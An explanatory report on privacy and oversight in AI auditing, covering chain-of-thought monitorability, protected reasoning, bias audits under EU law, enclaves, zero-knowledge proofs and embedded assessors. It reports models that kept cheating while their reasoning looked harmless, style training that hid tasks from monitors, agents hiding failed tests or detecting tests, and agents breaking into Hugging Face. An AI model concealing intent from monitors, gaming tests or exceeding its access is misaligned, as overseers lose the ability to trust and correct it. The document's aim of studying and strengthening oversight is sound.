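Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which puts little direct pressure on the reasoning to look acceptable. Korbak and colleagues warn that training the reasoning itself, for example to follow a certain style or avoid offensive content, might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites experiments by Baker and colleagues in which penalising bad reasoning made the reasoning look harmless, but the model kept cheating.

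A model could in principle learn to hide personal details in its reasoning without hiding harmful intentions. If an agent writes that it will send a patient's diagnosis to an insurer without permission, a monitor can recognise the problem without knowing the patient's name. But a monitor sometimes needs the details. In one of Otroshi Shahreza's tests, a user logged in as one person claimed to be someone else who was authorised to see a patient's record. Qwen3 8B disclosed the record in 91% of these cases, explaining away the mismatch in its reasoning. If the reasoning had used the same placeholder for both people, a monitor could not have seen the mismatch. Giving each person a consistent pseudonym would solve this particular problem.

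A more serious risk is that privacy training could change how openly a model reasons about everything else. No published study appears to have measured a monitor's accuracy before and after privacy training, so the evidence for this risk is indirect. The closest result is in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026), which found that training models to reason in particular styles made monitors worse at detecting hidden tasks, although the training included no examples of evading a monitor. Puerto and colleagues' training also includes style instructions, so this result is more relevant to their method than to Das and colleagues' examples of reasoning without personal details.

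The type of training may matter too. Puerto and colleagues trained on written examples partly because they feared that reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises a model's own attempts, would make reasoning harder to monitor. Das and colleagues propose reinforcement learning as a next step, with a penalty for each leak. The penalty would put direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, so a developer should test its effect on monitors first. Green and colleagues suggest that shorter reasoning could expose less personal data, but it carries a similar risk for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues warn that penalising length might cause a model to leave out important steps.

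Any damage may be reversible, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can make reasoning more informative to monitors, even in models where it had become less informative. It is still unclear how well these gains survive later training, and newer models can do more of their work without writing it down.

A direct test would give the same monitor three versions of the reasoning on tasks where some agents misbehave:

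- the original model's reasoning
- the same reasoning with personal details masked
- the reasoning of a model trained to leave them out

Suppose the monitor detected 90%, 88% and 70% of the misbehaviour respectively, at the same false-alarm rate. The missing details would then account for about 2 points of the loss, and changes in how the trained model reasons or behaves would account for the other 18. To find out whether privacy training in particular caused those changes, researchers would also need a model that had received the same amount of training on unrelated material.

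### Protecting reasoning without retraining the model

A developer can avoid this risk by leaving the model's reasoning alone and limiting who sees it. The table compares three ways to do this.

| Design | Customer can read | Provider's monitor can read | Provider's staff can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | A summary or nothing | The original | The original, if the provider stores it and its rules allow access |
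| Masking after monitoring | A masked version, if the provider shares it | The original | A masked version |
| Encrypted reasoning under zero data retention | Nothing, although the customer holds an encrypted copy | The original, while processing a request | Nothing under the normal policy |

#### Summaries

Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, says that customers are shown either a summary of Claude's reasoning or nothing. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning doesn't receive it. The guide says that summaries preserve the key ideas, but doesn't guarantee that they leave out personal details.

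Showing users summaries instead of raw reasoning may also help monitoring. Korbak and colleagues point out that if companies published raw reasoning, users could report problems in it, but companies might then feel pressure to train it to look safe to avoid embarrassment. A company that keeps the original private has less reason to do this. But customers and outside researchers cannot check whether a summary omits something important. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer's investigators can read only another model's summary of the agent's reasoning.

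#### Masking after the monitor

The timing of masking matters as much as its quality. Green and colleagues masked reasoning before the model answered, which made most of the models they tested less useful. If the provider instead masks the reasoning after the model has answered and the monitor has read the original, masking cannot affect either of them. An agent may need its earlier reasoning in later steps, so the provider would have to keep the original until the task ends. It could then store only the masked version for staff to review. The monitor's alerts need masking too, because they might quote the original.

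Ahrend and colleagues compared four kinds of filter for detecting personal data in reasoning: fixed patterns, a simple word-based classifier, a model that recognises names and similar items, and a larger language model acting as judge. No filter worked best for every model. During development, the judge sometimes wrote long responses that risked repeating the data it was meant to detect.

Filters also have trouble with conclusions that a model draws. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studied agents that combined harmless-looking information from several tools into a sensitive conclusion. Some of these conclusions appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. A filter that looks for names and account numbers could easily miss a sentence inferring that someone is pregnant.

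#### Encrypted reasoning

Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep a model's reasoning between requests, but the model may need it to continue a task. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic handle this. The provider encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request for the provider's server to decrypt. The customer cannot read or alter the reasoning, and the provider does not have to store it.

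This arrangement lets a monitor follow an agent's plan through a long task, because the earlier reasoning comes back with each request. After an incident, a customer that had kept the encrypted reasoning could also return it to the provider, which could decrypt it for an investigator if it still had the key. Opening an old record would require both the customer and the provider. Neither company appears to offer such a procedure, and a customer that had misused the model could delete the record.

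The protection has weaknesses. The same post reports that both companies' systems accepted one account's encrypted reasoning in another account, which suggests that each company uses a single key for all its customers' reasoning. The length of the encrypted text can also reveal something about its contents. Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that someone holding encrypted reasoning could recover it in readable form. Providers could reduce these risks by making each encrypted text usable only in the account and session that produced it. Until they do, customers should protect stored reasoning as carefully as the personal data it may contain.

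## Audits of models and records that the auditor may not see

An outside auditor may ask a company for a model's weights, its training data, records of users' conversations, and the ethnicity or other protected characteristics of the people the model makes decisions about. Some of these requests threaten people's privacy, and others mainly threaten trade secrets.

| Requested material | Personal privacy | Commercial secrecy |
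|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A concern if the model has memorised personal data | The main objection, along with the risk of theft |
| Training data | Serious if the data describe real people | Serious, because developers compete on their choice of data |
| Conversation records | The main objection | Mostly the secrets of business customers |
| Protected characteristics | The main objection | Rarely relevant |

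The most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so their owners have a strong reason to guard the weights. *Position* (2025) adds that companies and governments increasingly treat weight security as a matter of national security. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends protecting such material during an audit by combining contracts, on-site work under strict rules, and technology such as enclaves.

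### Bias audits and European law

Bias audits raise the clearest legal conflict. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, and an auditor wants to know whether the model treats ethnic groups equally. Ferry and colleagues describe three common measures. Statistical parity compares the share of each group that the model approves. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay the loan. Equalised odds also compares how often the model correctly refuses people who would not repay. The auditor cannot calculate any of these without knowing each applicant's ethnic group.

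The GDPR prohibits organisations from processing data about ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other "special categories" unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not on the list, so an auditor can compare men with women under the ordinary rules but needs an exception to compare ethnic groups. The exceptions include explicit consent and a substantial public interest recognised in law.

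Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 supplied such a law. It allowed providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider had to meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and keep them secure.
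- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.
- The provider's records explain why it needed the data.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias could keep some groups from getting public services. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

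The permission is now in a new Article 4a, which still lets providers use the data only "exceptionally" and when strictly necessary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. The law firm DLA Piper describes the safeguards as cumulative, so providers must meet all of them. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended a narrower rule that would allow such processing only where the harm from bias could be serious enough.

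Article 4a removes one legal obstacle but leaves two practical ones. A bank that never asked applicants about their ethnicity still has no data to analyse, and applicants may refuse to answer if it asks now. The condition that no other party may access the data also makes it difficult to involve an outside auditor. A lawyer might argue that an auditor who works under the bank's instructions is not another party, but such an auditor is less independent. Legally, the bank is safest if it runs the comparison itself and shows the auditor only the totals, but the auditor must then trust the bank's calculations.

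### Inferred group labels

An auditor without real labels can guess people's ethnicity from their names and addresses. Wrong guesses mix the groups together, which usually makes a difference between them look smaller. With two groups, A and B,

measured gap = true gap × (share of people labelled B who are really B − share of people labelled A who are really B)

Suppose the bank's model wrongly refuses 5% of applicants in the majority group and 15% in the minority, a true gap of 10 percentage points. The table shows the gap an auditor would measure if the guesses were equally accurate for both groups.

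| Accuracy of the guesses | Measured gap, minority is 20% of applicants | Measured gap, minority is 5% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 6.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 80% | 4.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 70% | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |

When a minority is small, an auditor who guesses people's group correctly 95% of the time still misses half the gap between the groups, because about half of the people labelled as minority members are actually from the majority.

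An auditor who knows how accurate the guesses are can correct for this by dividing the measured gap by the bracketed term in the formula. Measuring their accuracy requires real labels for a sample of people, perhaps volunteers who explicitly consent. The correction also magnifies random error. In the 5% column, an auditor whose guesses are 90% accurate would have to multiply both the gap and its margin of error by about three.

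The formula assumes that the auditor's wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's mistakes. If the model disadvantages people with recognisably foreign names, and the auditor guesses ethnicity from names, the auditor will pick out the people the model treats worst. The audit can then overstate the gap for the group as a whole. Inferred ethnicity is also likely to count as special category data under European law, so guessing does not avoid the legal conflict.

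Encrypted labels cause none of these errors, because the calculation uses people's real answers while hiding them from the company. Their drawbacks are that they require computation and that people must disclose their ethnicity to someone. Adding noise to the resulting error rates to protect members of small groups would separately make those rates less accurate.

### ChatGPT conversations as evidence

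The copyright suit by *The New York Times* and other newspapers against OpenAI is a rare case of outsiders inspecting users' conversations on a large scale. A court had ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, and the newspapers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI argued that retrieving and anonymising the logs would be technically burdensome and raise privacy concerns.

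According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, the newspapers then asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million. It delivered them in December 2025, allegedly with so many redactions that they were unusable.

The redactions may have mattered more than the smaller sample. If one conversation in a million reproduces an article, 20 million conversations would contain about 20 examples and 120 million would contain about 120. The margin of error on the estimated rate would be about 44% with the smaller sample and 18% with the larger, so either could show whether copying was common. But news articles are full of names, dates and places, and software that masks these details to protect users may also mask the words an investigator needs to recognise a copied passage.

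In July 2026 the newspapers asked the judge to penalise OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* summarises their accusations that the company deleted logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs. According to Сизов's account, the newspapers relied partly on April testimony by an OpenAI privacy engineer. The testimony allegedly revealed that OpenAI had collected about 78 million anonymised conversations before the suit began and later used a Bloom filter to detect copied text in ChatGPT's answers. A Bloom filter is a compact table of fingerprints that lets software check whether a passage is probably in a collection. It finds every exact match but sometimes reports false ones.

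24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users. If the 78 million conversations existed, the argument that anonymising logs was too burdensome looks weaker. Handing them over might still have been unsafe, because anonymisation that is adequate for a company's own staff may not be enough for an opponent in court.

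*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the publishers in the case were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide some or all of the claims without a trial.

A search tool like the alleged filter could help answer such questions with less intrusion. Software could search the original conversations on the company's own machines, count the matches, and release only the matching passages with personal details masked. Because the masking would happen after the search, it could not hide a match from the software. The other side would still need to check that the software searched all the logs and used the right list of articles. The next three methods are meant to provide that kind of assurance.

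### Tests inside an enclave

Enclaves can keep a model secret from the auditor and the test secret from the company, as in the small trials that Brundage and colleagues mention. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype and published its speed and cost. An audit has five steps:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the code that will score the answers.
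2. The enclave proves which software it is running. The company then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the software.
4. The enclave releases one overall result, with a signed statement that ties it to fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. A public log records the statement.
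5. When the company later serves the model from an enclave, each answer comes with proof that it was produced by a model with that result.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use step 5 to prove in court that the model driving the car was the one that had passed the audit.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had little memory and could not use AI chips, so they compressed each weight to four bits. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three tests. The table compares the enclave with the same compressed model on four ordinary processor cores and with an uncompressed version on an Nvidia chip.

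| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, writing 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the Nvidia chip, and the enclave costs 48 times as much. The enclave itself causes very little of the delay, since it was only 10% slower than the same number of ordinary cores. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on an AI chip to reduce the total overhead to about five times. That may be pessimistic, since Hazy Research measured a slowdown of less than 1% on such hardware.

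Compression is a more serious problem because the audited model differs somewhat from the one people use. The enclave can prove that the small version was made from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. Their accuracy differed by 7.5 points. Compression can also undo unlearning, so a large model might pass a test for dangerous knowledge that its compressed version fails, or the reverse. An enclave with enough memory for the full model would solve this.

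The signed statement proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test was any good. The questions may be too easy, or the model may detect the test and behave better than usual. A company could also take a test repeatedly and publish only its best result. Suppose a model gives toxic responses to 3% of prompts, and passes a 500-prompt test if it gives ten or fewer. It has an 11% chance of passing once, but a 70% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with fresh prompts. The rules for such audits therefore need to require companies to publish every attempt.

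Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the audit on several makers' enclaves would give more confidence in the result but make a leak more likely, because an attacker who broke any one enclave could read the model and the test.

### Zero-knowledge proofs about training

With zero-knowledge proofs, an auditor does not need to trust hardware and can check how a company trained a model as well as how the model performs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called ZkAudit, which works in two stages.

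In the first stage, the company publishes a cryptographic commitment to each training example. A public source of random numbers determines the order of the examples in training. The company then trains the model, produces a proof for each batch that it updated the weights correctly, and publishes a commitment to the final weights. In the second stage, someone proposes an audit function F, such as a check for a copyrighted picture. The company calculates F(data, weights) privately and publishes the answer, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

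Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested this on a small film recommender and on versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier whose standard form has about 3.5 million weights. Proving one training step on one image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. Good results required high precision, at which the verified classifiers were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate than normally trained ones. At the highest precision, one machine producing proofs one after another would take almost four days to prove a single training pass through 1,020 flower photographs.

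The researchers estimated what several audits would cost in rented computing:

| Question | Cost |
|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank a film suspiciously low? (within 5 percentage points) | $0.42 |
| The same question, within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| How would recommendations change if the company had trained the model differently? | $8,456 |
| Does any of 1,020 training images resemble a copyright holder's picture? | $108 |

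The third audit costs far more than the others because the company has to train the model twice and prove both runs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say even this cost compares favourably with that of a financial audit of a large American company, which is $13 million on average.

They estimate that a demographic audit would also cost $108, because it needs the same amount of computation as the copyright audit. But they ran it on the flower photographs, which contain no information about ethnicity, so the run didn't measure how accurate such an audit would be. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes another system, Confidential-PROFITT, whose proofs can cover fairness. They show that a decision tree was trained under fairness constraints while keeping the tree and the data secret.

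ZkAudit proves that the company followed the stated procedure on the committed data. It does not protect against poisoned data, since a correct calculation on poisoned records still produces a poisoned model. If training started from an existing public model, the proof does not cover the data used to train that model. The copyright check can miss a copy that its similarity measure does not recognise. The system also reveals the model's architecture, but not its weights.

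The proof reveals only the answer, but the answer can itself be private. If F checks whether the training data include Anna's medical file, a truthful "yes" reveals that she was a patient. The company therefore needs the right to refuse some questions, or F must add noise to provide differential privacy.

Scale is the main obstacle. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 2,000 times as many weights as MobileNet, and its developers trained it on trillions of tokens. Later systems such as Kaizen combine the proofs of many training steps more efficiently, but *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) judges that proving even a single use of a model with tens of billions of weights takes too much computation, and proving its training would take far more. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional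 audits in which the evidence must not depend on trusting any hardware, and enclaves or spot checks for systems that handle requests continuously.

### Joint computation on data that neither side can read

In secure multi-party computation, two or more parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. It is a natural fit for the bank's bias audit. An independent statistics office could hold applicants' ethnicity, with their consent, while the bank holds the model's mistakes. Let gᵢ be 1 if applicant i belongs to the minority and 0 otherwise, and let eᵢ be 1 if the model made a mistake about that applicant. The number of mistakes in the minority is

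Σ gᵢ · eᵢ

Each side splits its numbers into random shares. To split a 1, the office might keep 37 and send the bank −36, which tells the bank nothing without the other share. The two sides can add shared numbers by adding their shares separately. Multiplication takes more work. Suppose g = 1 and e = 1, and the two sides already hold shares of three random numbers, a = 5, b = 3 and c = a · b = 15, which neither side knows in full. They reveal only the differences g − a = −4 and e − b = −2, and then calculate

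g · e = c + (g − a) · b + (e − b) · a + (g − a) · (e − b) = 15 − 12 − 10 + 8 = 1

The revealed differences look random because a and b are random and the arithmetic wraps around, as in secure aggregation. Each side gets a share of the product for each applicant and adds up its shares. The sides then combine these sums and learn only the total.

For 10,000 applicants, this takes 10,000 multiplications, which is a small job. A language model with eight billion weights needs roughly eight billion multiplications for every token, as well as other operations that are harder to do on shares. Training is even harder. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate, from a rough calculation rather than a measurement, that training an eight-layer image network this way, with protection against participants who cheat, could require sending up to five petabytes of data, at a cost of about $450,000.

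Joint computation is therefore better suited to comparing a model's finished decisions with sensitive labels than to running the model. It also does not show that the inputs are true. A bank that wanted to look fair could enter a false list of mistakes, and the total would be wrong even if the computation were correct. The bank could prevent suspicion by committing to its decisions as it makes them, before anyone chooses which applicants to audit. Sending the bank shares of ethnicity data might also count as giving another party access to that data.

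### Assessors on company premises

A company can instead let auditors see confidential material under supervision. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early version of this, in which AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

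OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* went further in November 2026 by bringing in staff from four outside organisations.

| Organisation | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
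| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the rules in the most detail. Transluce's staff work at OpenAI on devices that OpenAI provides, and OpenAI approves each person in advance. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

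Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to its executives and the committee, which Transluce can also approach directly.

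Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also bar it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain publicly how redactions or refusals limited its conclusions. OpenAI had set out general principles for assessors in September, which include giving a company time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

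The programme has drawn criticism because Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think it falls far short, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but sees the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work for OpenAI than an independent assessment.

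The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is probably the most damaging restriction. A company may use such a model internally for months, and the public would learn nothing from Transluce about a fault that appeared only in that model. The redaction rule is also very broad. "Non-public information" could include a user's name in a transcript, which assessors should remove anyway, but also a technical detail that is merely embarrassing. If OpenAI had to label each redaction as personal data, a trade secret or a security risk, readers could see how much of the missing evidence was removed to protect someone's privacy.

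### What a fixed test cannot find

Despite these restrictions, people working inside a company can discover problems that nobody thought to test for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for instance on whether the company's monitors cover every use.

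In METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), two researchers with deep access spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own agents. They found that when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs. Questioning a model in an enclave could not have revealed this, because the fault was in the company's practice. OpenAI has since begun monitoring those runs for its most capable models.

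In an open-ended investigation, an assessor can also use each finding to decide what to ask next. An assessor who reads a transcript in which an agent hides a failed test can check whether training rewarded this, look for the behaviour in earlier versions of the model, and ask the engineers whether they knew. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that reading models' raw reasoning helped assessors recognise behaviour they might have missed from the outputs alone. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave releases only a single score, which protects the model and the test but gives the auditor no failures to examine.

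Embedded assessors' freedom to investigate also makes their results harder for others to verify. Anyone can check the signature on an enclave's result, but readers of an embedded assessment have to trust the assessors' judgement and may never see some of the evidence. An embedded assessment also takes skilled people months, while a company can repeat an automated test for every new version of a model.

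The two methods can support each other. Once on-site assessors have found that an agent hides failed tests, they can write tasks that bring out this behaviour and keep them secret from the company, so that it cannot train the model to pass them. An enclave could then run the tasks on each later version and publish the results. The assessors would still have to return from time to time, since a new version may misbehave in ways that the old tasks do not bring out.
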